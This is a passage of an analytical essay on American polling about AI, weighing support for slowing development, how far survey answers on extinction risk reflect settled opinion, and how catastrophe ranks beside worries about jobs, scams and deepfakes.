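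CBS News found the same combination in September 2026: most adults wanted AI development slowed, and most also thought the US must develop AI faster than China. These views are compatible if the US has a comfortable lead or if China would slow down too. Few people seem to think the US has such a lead. Gallup found that 12% thought the US was moving ahead of other countries in AI, 34% thought it was keeping pace, and 22% thought it was falling behind.

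Mentioning rival countries can also make people want more control over AI. When AIPI asked likely voters about their main goal for AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate. So someone who worries about China may want tighter rules on sharing AI technology but oppose a slowdown at home.

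Support looks weaker when pollsters spell out the case against a policy. When AIPI asked about shared international safety standards and told respondents that opponents fear China would carry on without restrictions, 55% supported the standards and 26% opposed them. 82% agreed with an AIPI statement, given without a counterargument, that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Part of that gap must come from the difference between the policies, because some people like safety but dislike international agreements. A cleaner test would ask about one policy and give the counterargument to a random half of the sample.

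Two older results suggest that majority support can hold when a question includes more detail or a counterargument. In AIPI's 2023 polling, 72% favored slowing AI and 8% opposed it. When the question was more detailed, support was still 72%, but opposition was 15%. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports on a September 2023 YouGov survey for AIPI in which five different questions included the argument "better us than China", and a majority rejected it each time. Both results come from an organization that wants a cautious policy and predate the AI systems people use now.

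Losing medical advances would probably reduce support for slowing AI more than losing a race with other countries would. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts, compared with 70% for economic growth and 60% for competition with other countries. No risk got more than 64% as a reason against development. But people rated each reason separately, so they didn't have to weigh cures against the risks.

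What someone ought to choose depends on how much safety she expects a slowdown to buy. Suppose that slowing AI would delay a treatment by five years, and that the treatment would save a million lives a year. The delay would then cost five million lives. With 8.3 billion people alive, a slowdown would save that many in expectation if it cut the chance of extinction by

$$\frac{5\ \text{million}}{8.3\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.06\ \text{percentage points}$$

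A voter should accept this delay without much hesitation if she thinks slowing would cut the risk by a whole percentage point, but she should refuse it, however frightened of AI she is, if she thinks slowing would only give the lead to a less careful country. None of the questions in the table asks people which of these effects they expect.

### Why people want AI slowed

Belief in a high risk of extinction can't fully explain the majorities for slowing. In an October 2026 poll covered by The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI causes human extinction, and 65% saw a high risk that it eliminates many jobs. Even if everyone in the 33% thinks AI is developing too fast, they make up only about half of the 64% who told AP-NORC the same. The rest must have another reason or think a moderate risk of extinction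 is enough.

Worry about jobs could explain some of the support for slowing AI. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026), a survey from March, found that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want it restricted. CBS found a similar pattern in September. But it also found that people who expect job losses are more pessimistic about AI in other respects, so general pessimism could explain both answers. Other motives are unrelated to jobs or extinction. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who told the Associated Press that she was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulating AI, uses it regularly at work and worries about children and privacy. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new data centers, according to the October poll, and people who fight one because of noise or their electricity bills are also,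 in effect, trying to slow AI down.

The published results of the September polls don't break down people's reasons for wanting AI slowed. The Bryson Gillette survey comes closest, because it asked whether various risks were good reasons not to develop advanced AI. For superhuman AI, 66% said possible human extinction was a good reason, and 66% said the same about systems becoming impossible to control. For less advanced, expert-level AI, 61% said mass unemployment was a good reason. These percentages are too close together to tell us much about people's main motive, and people can consider something a good reason without it being their own.

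The wording of the answers may also have confused people. The scale ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", and 23% put potential human extinction on the bad side. Some of them may have thought it a poor reason to hold back, but others may have meant that extinction would be bad.

In the survey, 79% of people who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. Among the highest scorers, the 79% was a larger share than for any other risk on the list. The lowest scorers were less moved by every risk, not just extinction. If the gap reflects knowledge of AI and not just how carefully people read the questions, catastrophe may be a more common motive among people who follow AI closely than among the rest of the public.

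People's reasons for wanting AI slowed matter because different fears require different policies. A truck driver who wants AI slowed to protect his job might be satisfied with a ban on driverless trucks, which would do nothing about an AI system that escapes human control. To separate these motives, a pollster could ask a random half of respondents to assume that the government guarantees everyone's income, then see how far their support for slowing AI falls below the other half's. The remaining support would be a better guide to how much weight people give to catastrophe, although some of it would still come from worries about children or privacy.

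A voter can also oppose a slowdown because she fears catastrophe. If she expects China to build dangerous AI first and handle it worse, she may want American companies to hurry. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, she would probably be among the 13% who called slowing down a bad thing, along with people who don't think AI is dangerous.

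## How far can these answers be trusted as settled opinions?

A majority for slowing AI would mean little if half the people in it might have answered differently a week later, and the same is true of polls on extinction. Most people have had no reason to form a view on whether AI will end humanity, but few refuse to answer when a pollster asks. Rethink Priorities said of its April 2023 poll that it still needed to do more to ensure its questions captured real attitudes rather than "pseudo-opinions".

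### People who answer without an opinion

This worry goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which used interviews that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides on whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, and they switched about as often over two years as over four. If people had really been changing their minds, more of them would have switched over the longer period. Converse concluded that a minority held a firm view and the rest were in effect answering at random, giving what he called non-attitudes.

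Pollsters have to question the same people again to find out whether individual opinions are settled, because a total can stay steady while many people change their answers. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 600 of them have never thought about it and pick an answer at random. About 300 of those 600 will say yes. If 180 of the other 400 also say yes, the total is 48%. If the 600 pick at random again a year later and the other 400 keep their answers, the total will still be about 48%, although about 300 people will have changed sides.

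*Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) gives an example from personal finance. The Survey of Consumer Finances asked American households in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they would take. In the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, the average moved only from 1.72 to 1.83 on a four-point scale. But the correlation between a person's two answers was 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The 2008 financial crisis came in between, so some people had good reason to change their answers. Still, people have to deal with their own money, so it would be surprising if their answers about human extinction were much steadier.

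Converse may have been too harsh. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that vague questions cause much of the switching, because someone with a stable view can waver between two answers when neither fits it well. For example, a respondent who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might call it "somewhat likely" in March and "not very likely" in June without having changed her mind.

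No national panel seems to have asked the same Americans about AI and extinction more than once. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Their positive and negative attitudes toward AI both weakened, while they reported depending on it more. The group is too small and unusual to represent the country, and the questions weren't about catastrophe.

At the Harvard book talk, Kestin and Soares asked the same people about extinction twice, about an hour apart, and 61% gave the same answer both times. The share was 40% among people who had heard a little about the subject before the talk, 52% among those who had heard a moderate amount and 75% among those who had heard a great deal. So people who know the arguments seem to have steadier opinions, as one would expect if many of the others were guessing. But an hour is short enough for people to remember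 their first answer, and some of the audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

"Not sure" answers are a cruder guide, but national polls do record them. The undecided share was 16% on Pew's question about the pace of AI and 32% on the Reuters/Ipsos question about slowing it. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank on marriage and family policy, found that 27% had no opinion on a proposal in Congress for a moratorium on AI regulation (*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, 2025).

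A high "not sure" share is partly good news, because fewer of the remaining answers are guesses. Polls in which almost everyone takes a side deserve more caution.

### People who agree with whatever they are told

Acquiescence bias is a more specific problem. Someone who agrees that AI will probably destroy humanity might also have agreed that it probably won't, if the pollster had offered that statement instead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of regulatory preferences, avoids this bias in one question by asking whether AI presents "an opportunity or a risk" on a seven-point scale. But it then asks whether people agree that AI requires regulation, which is open to the same bias.

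A 2023 supplement to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a long-running study of how Americans see AI, raises the most doubts about whether these answers are settled opinions. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) report asking 1,099 US adults between May and July whether they agreed with a series of statements. Of those with an opinion, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, 57.2% that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems, and 72.4% that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world.

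The same people answered all three questions. The first two shares add up to 105.1%, so if everyone had an opinion, at least 5.1% agreed both that AI will probably wipe out humanity and that humanity will be able to control it. The real overlap could be much larger. If people's answers to one statement had no bearing on their answers to the other, it would be about 27%:

$$0.479 \times 0.572 \approx 0.274$$

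The overlap could also be zero, because the percentages leave out people with no opinion. Suppose that out of every 1,000 respondents, 100 had no opinion about extinction and a different 100 had none about control. Then 431 would have agreed with the first statement and 515 with the second. The total is 946, which is less than 1,000, so possibly nobody agreed with both. The data are public, so anyone could count the true overlap.

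People who did agree with both statements may still have had consistent views. Humanity could keep AI under control and a government could still use it to kill everyone, or people might be able to control AI but carelessly fail to. The two figures suggest, but don't prove, that some answers aren't firmly held. Pauketat and colleagues described the supplement as a one-off, and no later wave seems to have repeated these statements.

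The survey also contains a better test of yes-saying, because it put one policy to people both ways round. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, report the average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" averaged 4.90. The same statement with "oppose" in place of "support" averaged 3.40. If everyone had answered consistently, the two averages would add up to 8, and they add up to 8.30. If yes-saying raised both by the same amount *d*, then

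$$2d = 4.90 + 3.40 - 8 = 0.30, \quad \text{so } d = 0.15$$

Yes-saying doesn't account for the support for slowing AI. Subtracting 0.15 leaves average support at 4.75, still clearly above the midpoint of 4. The yes-saying could also be concentrated in a small group, since just 5% of respondents strongly agreeing with both statements would produce the whole excess of 0.30, but that wouldn't explain the support either.

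The extinction statement does less well. Answers to it averaged 3.86, with a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the answers are) of 2.03. If people had chosen among the seven answers at random, the average would have been 4 and the standard deviation 2. On its own, then, the spread of answers to this question looks almost the same as random guessing would produce.

But the answers can't all be noise, because they fit with people's other answers. Bullock and colleagues combined the extinction statement with three others about AI doing harm. People who scored higher on this scale were more in favor of slowing AI (a correlation of 0.60) and trusted AI less (−0.43). A tendency to agree with any statement would have pushed the second correlation in the positive direction, since the trust questions were also statements to agree with. Still, people may have been expressing a general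 dislike of AI rather than a view about extinction in particular.

Poll respondents also don't agree with every statement they are given. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll in which only 32% of voters agreed with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing our civilization has created and that developing it is a moral obligation, while 31% disagreed. If a habit of agreeing were strong enough to produce the large majorities for caution, more voters should have agreed with this statement too. The remaining 37% took neither side, which makes sense for a statement that combines several grand claims.

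Some respondents are careless. In another survey, some participants didn't take all the questions seriously and gave obviously contradictory answers, according to its own write-up, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (xrisk is short for existential risk).

### Naming the danger first

Asking people whether AI might end humanity also suggests to them that it might. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers after reading the questions, arguing that they promote the idea of AI as an existential threat. If such questions can influence researchers, they should more easily influence people who have never thought about the subject.

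YouGov faced the same objection in April 2023, when it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about AI causing the end of the human race. Respondents had already been asked two questions that mentioned AI overtaking human intelligence and technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov changed the design and ran the question again within days.

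| | First poll, April 3, 2023 | Second poll, April 7–11, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20,810 adults | 1,000 adult citizens |
| Earlier questions | Will AI become more intelligent than people? Should developers pause some AI work, given the "profound risks"? | How likely is humanity to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years? How concerned are you about that, whatever the cause? |
| Causes of extinction offered | AI only | AI and eight others |
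| Chance to call extinction by AI impossible | No | Yes, and those who took it skipped the question on concern |
| Called it impossible | Not applicable | 10% |
| Very concerned | 19% | 18% |
| Somewhat concerned | 27% | 28% |

The total was 46% both times. This is good evidence that the earlier questions about AI hadn't produced the result, and that people weren't calling themselves concerned only because they had no way to reject the premise. But YouGov changed several things at once, and some of the effects may have canceled out. For example, dropping the phrase "profound risks" should have made people calmer, but opening with the end of humanity may have alarmed them. The second poll could also have missed a small change, since its margin of error was about 3 points.

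Other results from the second poll suggest that naming a danger does raise concern. Before being asked about any specific cause, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending. When asked about specific causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, 66% about world war, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. AI came fifth of the nine causes, followed by an act of God (42%), an asteroid impact (37%), a global inability to have children (31%) and an alien invasion (25%). The gap between 43% and 66% means that at least 23% of the sample were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity but not about humanity ending. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the common mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. One in ten respondents was concerned about all nine causes.

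Few people mention AI when they have to come up with the causes themselves. Rethink Priorities cites a survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on extinction risks, in which about 7% of American respondents did so. An open question measures salience, not concern, so the other 39 points of YouGov's 46% may still reflect real concern. But the gap suggests that many of the people who report concern would not have brought up AI without a pollster's prompt.

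### Changing a few words

In its second April 2023 poll, YouGov tested how much wording matters by giving randomly chosen parts of its sample different versions of a question about a proposed six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. When the question included no arguments, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. When it mentioned the open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, 61% were in favor and 19% against. When it also included the critics' reply that AI could bring enormous benefits, the split was 60% to 20%.

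YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, which is fair for large effects, but each version went to only about 333 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a 5-point difference. The biggest gap was between two polls that used identical wording. The version with the open letter got 69% support in the first poll, 8 points more than in the second, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that size. Earlier questions in the first poll may explain it, since they had just raised the prospect of AI outthinking people. The second poll also covered only citizens, though that should hardly matter here.

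Rethink Priorities asked about the pause in the same month, with more changes to the question. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, described the views of others who disagreed, and offered a neutral option. Support fell to 51% and opposition rose to 25%, with 20% neutral and 4% unsure. Many of the people who supported the pause in YouGov's poll would probably have chosen a neutral option if they had been offered one.

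The way a poll describes AI may have far larger effects. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm. About two months later, Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in two months, and the polls differed in at least two ways. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which sounds rather alarming. Rethink Priorities also offered more degrees of good and harm, which gave people with moderate views an answer that fit. It isn't clear which difference mattered more.

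### Who pays for the question

Campaign groups pay for many polls on AI, and they can word questions to get results that help their case without falsifying anything. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute (2025), which wants stricter policy on AI, asked voters about a bill to make the government's AI Safety Institute permanent. The question listed testing facilities, prizes for breakthroughs, shared datasets and international cooperation, but mentioned no costs or objections. Forty-seven percent supported the bill and 16% opposed it. An opponent could have asked whether taxpayers should fund prizes for AI developers, and would probably have got a different answer about the same bill.

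Groups on the other side can use the same technique as polls that name extinction before asking about a pause. America's New Majority Project asked people to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, then reported a "shift in opinion" on rapid AI development in the US.

Press reports also tend to lose the details of a poll. TIME reported the institute's 83% figure for an accidental AI catastrophe as the view of Americans, although the poll sampled voters.

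Still, sponsors can't get whatever answer they want. The AI Policy Institute told respondents only about the bill's attractive features, yet 38% weren't sure about it. The cautious option also wins in polls by Gallup and Fox News, neither of which campaigns for a slowdown.

A fairer approach is to brief people on both sides first. In its questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland describes AI's benefits before the concerns, such as attackers using AI to take down energy grids or seize control of weapons systems. It also explains that some of these dangers are long-term or hypothetical. Briefings make people's answers more considered but less typical, because the rest of the public hasn't read them.

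### What survives

Support for caution holds up best. In all of these versions, at least 51% supported the 2023 pause and no more than 25% opposed it. On a federal agency to regulate AI, Monmouth found 55% in favor and 41% against, while Rethink Priorities, with very similar wording, found 70% and 21%. Both polls found majority support, though the margin was more than three times as large in the second. Support for specific rules also seems durable. The University of Maryland reports that support for two AI policies, one of them a ban on deepfakes in political campaigns, has moved by no more than a few points since 2024, when it stood at 84% and 83%.

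The polls support the claims that a substantial minority of Americans is willing to call extinction from AI likely and that very few rule it out. They don't establish that most Americans expect it. The Yahoo/YouGov poll found a majority, but differently worded polls found a minority within months, so neither result can stand as the public's settled view.

Concern also changes over time, even when the question wording stays the same. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports that 36% of adults in a late 2024 YouGov poll were concerned about AI ending the human race, down 10 points from April 2023. That drop is too large to be chance. By June 2025, concern had risen back to 43%. Anyone who quotes one of these numbers as what Americans think should probably allow for 10 points either way, on top of the margin of error.

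How strongly people hold these opinions is the hardest thing to establish. The share who are "very concerned" was steady in 2023, at 19% and 18% in April and 18% in YouGov's November poll of 1,989 adults. These may be the same people each time, but people answering at random, as Converse described, could produce the same totals. Answers like "very concerned" and "strongly agree" are also a poor guide to how sure people are. Before the Harvard talk, 73% of the audience strongly agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, but only 17% were very or completely confident in their own estimate of that risk.

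Party politics could change even the support for caution. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found little partisan division over AI, and Matt Levendusky, a political scientist there, says the public is waiting to see what politicians will do. People often take their views on unfamiliar issues from the party they trust, so opinion could split quickly if the parties take opposing sides. Republican opinion may shift more, since 33% of Trump's voters had no opinion on the proposed moratorium, compared with 20% of Harris's.

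## Among worries about AI, where does catastrophe rank beside jobs, scams and deepfakes?

Catastrophe usually ranks below job losses and hacking when pollsters supply a list of worries, but people answering in their own words mention losing control of AI more often than jobs or scams. The order of worries within one survey is more trustworthy than any single percentage in it. A scary introduction or a habit of agreeing with survey statements can raise the share of people who say AI might end humanity, but it should also raise the shares who worry about jobs and scams.

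### A disaster that ranked below data privacy

Zhang and Dafoe made an early and detailed comparison in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In June 2018, they showed 2,000 American adults five problems each, picked at random from a list of 13. Respondents said how likely each problem was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, then rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage it carefully, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

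People rated privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and digital manipulation (fake or harmful content online) as the most likely and most important problems. They rated a middle group, which included unemployment caused by automation, about 7 points less likely. "Critical AI systems failure" was another 5 points lower. The survey described it as accidents in military systems or infrastructure that could "cause 10 percent or more of all humans to die". People rated this less important than a vaguer item about AI systems acting against human values, whose only example was "physically harming people".

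Zhang and Dafoe think people had already discounted a disaster that kills hundreds of millions for being improbable, so the importance rating combines how bad a problem would be with how likely it is. They don't conclude that Americans care more about their data than about those deaths. If they are right, anyone who discounts the disaster again for its low probability is counting that probability twice.

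The likelihood answers don't support a large enough discount, however. Take a respondent who sees a 70% chance that privacy problems will affect many people and a 58% chance that critical failures will. (The percentages are invented, but the gap between them is about the one in the survey.) If she multiplies likelihood by badness, the two problems come out equally important when the failure is only

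$$\frac{0.70}{0.58} \approx 1.2$$

times as bad as the privacy problems. Hardly anyone would say that about the death of a tenth of humanity. If she thinks it is 10,000 times as bad, she has to put its chance below 0.007% before it ranks lower.

Her real estimate might be that low. The survey asked whether the problem would "impact large numbers of people", and a failed power grid could do that without killing a tenth of the world. All 13 problems also averaged between 2 and 3, near the top of the importance scale, so the disaster couldn't have scored far above privacy however bad people thought it was. Some items named a remedy as well as a problem. The unemployment item was about guaranteeing a good standard of living to people who lose their jobs, and a respondent who dislikes that policy might have rated it low while worrying a lot about jobs.

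A better test of the discounting explanation is to ask people how significant a disaster would be if it happened. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which surveyed 4,800 Americans in June 2024. On a scale from 1 to 10, respondents rated existential risks as less likely over the next ten years than immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. This fits the explanation, but they also rated existential risks about as significant as immediate harms if either occurred.

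Because respondents were told to assume each outcome would happen, they should have rated existential catastrophe clearly worse than biased software. On average, they rated it only slightly worse. A ten-point scale can't show that catastrophe is millions of times worse, but it can show more of a difference than that. Some people may give a low score to any outcome they find far-fetched, even when told to assume it. Unless that fully explains the ratings, they are fairly direct evidence that people underweight catastrophe because they underestimate how bad it would be, rather than how likely it is.

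### Lists of worries in 2025 and 2026

News coverage probably influenced the 2018 ranking. Mark Zuckerberg had testified to Congress about Facebook's Cambridge Analytica data leak two months before the survey, and Zhang and Dafoe note that the media had covered all the top-rated problems widely. The age pattern has changed since then. In 2018, 85% of people over 73 called each problem very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. In the October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll covered by The Pulse of NH, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older.

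Human control now ranks much higher. The AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Because respondents rated importance, the poll doesn't show whether they would choose human control over protecting workers. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *The Terminator*, said his main concern was job losses, including his own. "Human control" also covers more than preventing catastrophe, such as having a doctor check an AI diagnosis.

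Extinction was one of five dangers named in the October poll, and it came last. 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% of greater economic inequality and 33% of human extinction. Respondents were judging how likely each outcome is, so the ranking doesn't mean they care least about extinction. Someone who thinks large job losses are 90% likely and extinction 10% likely should rate job losses as the higher risk but still fear extinction more.

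Deepfakes are harder to rank because pollsters tend to ask about their effects. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) covers a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,446 adults in August 2025, in which 77% worried that AI could stir up political chaos, 71% worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% worried about the electricity it uses. Reuters linked the worry about political chaos to realistic fake videos, though such chaos could have other causes.

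Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears also found slightly more fear of political harm from AI than of economic harm. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that 51.9% feared AI harming the political process and 49.7% feared it hurting the economy, with a margin of error of 3.79 points. According to the article, Chapman had never asked about AI before, so the headline's "for the first time" doesn't show that fear has grown. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) lists three other AI fears that ranked lower: harm to the environment, replacement of people at work and damage to personal relationships.

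None of those five fears involves mass death, so the survey can't show where an AI catastrophe would rank among them. Fear of another world war tied with fear of AI's harm to politics, at 51.9%, which suggests that Americans do report fearing mass death, at least when the cause is familiar.

In the September 2026 CBS News poll, more people worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own. This shows whom people expect to cause the harm but little about how much harm they expect, so it isn't good evidence that everyday harms worry them more than catastrophe. Misuse covers everything from a cloned voice on the phone to an engineered plague, and someone who expects terrorists to kill millions with an AI-designed virus counts as worried about misuse.

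In one poll, more voters still saw harm to privacy than to jobs. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% of voters told Fox News in April that AI mostly hurts privacy, while 13% said it helps. On creating jobs in the US, 56% said it hurts and 21% said it helps.

### Jobs in general and one's own job

Worry about jobs is growing quickly. In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) calls job replacement the biggest fear for most people, citing a similar increase in Pew's polling, from 64% in 2024 to 71%. Pew's figure doesn't support that claim, because it measures how many people expect fewer jobs and doesn't measure whether they fear this more than anything else AI might do.

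People are much less worried about their own jobs. Among employed adults in the Quinnipiac survey, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier, and only 10% were very concerned. Gallup found similar figures, with 27% of workers worried about technology making their jobs obsolete, seven points more than the year before (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Since both pollsters found similar increases, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

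Retirees don't explain the gap between 70% and 30%, because 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers also expected fewer jobs overall. Most people who expect AI to destroy jobs don't seem to expect to lose their own, which counts against the idea that people rank jobs above catastrophe only because job losses would affect them personally. They may, however, be thinking of their children's jobs.

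Job losses may be easier to believe in because people think AI companies want them. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that big majorities in May saw replacing human workers as one of the reasons companies encourage people to use AI. Hardly anyone is trying to cause human extinction, so people have to accept a more complicated account of how it could happen before they worry about it.

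Many people have experience with deepfakes. Quinnipiac found that 28% of adults had shared a video and later discovered that AI had generated it. It also found that 42% weren't confident they could tell a fake video from a real one, though the two groups no doubt overlap somewhat.

### What people say without a list

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) has the best evidence on which AI risks come to mind first. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, and 57% rated AI's risks for society as high or very high. Pew asked that group to explain the main reason in their own words, then sorted the answers by theme.

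The most common kind of reason, given by 27% in Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for example by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves. Another 18% mentioned the difficulty of telling what is true, 17% people's ability to control AI, and 11% crime and other malicious uses. According to New Space Economy (2025), 9% mentioned job losses.

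The table compares these answers with the October 2026 list. The categories match only roughly.

| Worry | Share who see a high risk, from a list (The Pulse of NH) | Main reason given by people who rate AI's risks high (Pew Research Center; jobs from New Space Economy) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, scams and other crime | 73% (hacking) | 11% |
| Job losses | 65% | 9% |
| Weaker human abilities | 62% (making decisions without AI) | 27% |
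| False information | No figure | 18% |
| Loss of control or extinction | 33% (extinction) | 17% (control) |

Hacking and jobs rank first on the list but last in the open-ended answers. People can expect AI to eliminate jobs without considering that its main problem, and a list doesn't let them show the difference. They may also see job losses less as a risk "for society" than as a problem for the people who lose their jobs.

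About 2,900 people explained their high ratings, so the one-point difference between false information and loss of control could easily be chance. Loss of control leads crime and jobs by too much for chance to explain. Jobs and scams therefore don't come to mind before losing control of AI, although deepfakes may come to mind about as often.

Control is a broad theme, though. Pew quotes one man under it who complained that society will be too slow to regulate AI and predicted "upheaval" for everyone. He may have meant extinction or unemployment. Pew asked the question only of the 57% of adults who saw high risks, so even if everyone in the 17% feared a catastrophe, they would make up only about 10% of all adults. Other people who fear a catastrophe could be in the crime category, if they expect criminals or terrorists to cause it.

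The survey may also have prompted its most popular answer. It asked whether AI would make people worse at creative thinking and forming relationships, and if those questions came first, they would have made people think of lost abilities. The results predate most of the recent increase in worry about jobs and the September 2026 calls from AI companies to slow down, so a repeat today might produce more answers about both.

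A more recent international survey suggests that people still raise loss of control unprompted. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Job losses, loss of human control and misuse were among the most common fears, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Zhang and Johnson don't give percentages for the three fears, so we can't tell how they ranked against each other.

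These answers are compatible with the Existential Risk Observatory's finding that only about 7% of Americans named AI when asked what might cause human extinction. The same person may think of machines taking over when they hear "AI" and of nuclear war when they hear "extinction". The fear of AI takeover comes to mind fairly readily once someone has mentioned AI, so it is more likely to surface in a survey about technology than in an election.

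### How experts order the same risks

Experts don't agree on one overriding worry either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading each other's reasons. From a list of 24 kinds of risk, the experts picked the three that most concerned them over the next five years, and no risk got more than 26.8%.

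The top score, for weapons and cyberattacks, was about twice the 12.5% (3/24) that each risk would have received if the experts had spread their choices evenly. Power centralization came second with 23.5%, then disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous AI capabilities tied with "loss of consensus reality", roughly the loss of a shared sense of what is true, at 21.6%.

The public is therefore not alone in ranking other harms level with catastrophe or above it. Disinformation ranked about as high among these experts as AI systems that can deceive people or spread copies of themselves. But the study is weaker evidence about extinction, which wasn't one of the options. The list sorted risks mostly by cause, and its most popular category included biological and nuclear weapons, which could kill on a catastrophic scale. The five-year limit also favored harms that are already happening.

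The experts' choices didn't always match their estimates of harm. Overreliance on AI, which is close to the fear people most often volunteered to Pew, ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth for severity. Every expert could choose any concern, but only those who knew a risk well rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own field may stand out to them more, or that the severity scale missed something they care about. If experts can worry most about risks they don't rate as most severe, the public's ranking of its worries is poor evidence that people have misjudged the danger.

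The severity ratings also make it harder to dismiss worry about jobs as a distraction. Without new precautions, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and weapons and cyberattacks 21.0%. With practical precautions, both estimates fell to 12%. The estimate for inequality and unemployment stayed at 11%, above the 9% for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

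"Catastrophe" here meant something much milder than extinction. An outcome counted if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Unemployment would presumably qualify through its economic cost. The percentages may also be too high. Some of the experts put themselves forward for the study, and Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

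### Do the worries compete?

If people can only worry so much about AI, concern about jobs and deepfakes could leave them less worried about catastrophe than they should be. Most of the public argument is about the opposite problem. Critics of extinction warnings say the warnings distract from harms AI is already causing.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants. Some people read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were or how much those outcomes would matter.

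The table shows how much the existential headlines changed ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 in the US) | May 2024 (3,000 in the US and UK) | June 2024 (4,800 in the US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
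| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible both times. In February they also made immediate harm seem more plausible, the opposite of a distraction effect. Only these three effects remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests the researchers ran.

The −0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it just misses the usual standard for statistical significance after the correction. It also did not appear in the larger June experiment. The design differed slightly, since people rated one statement of each kind in May and all of them in June, but a real effect of that size should probably have shown up again.

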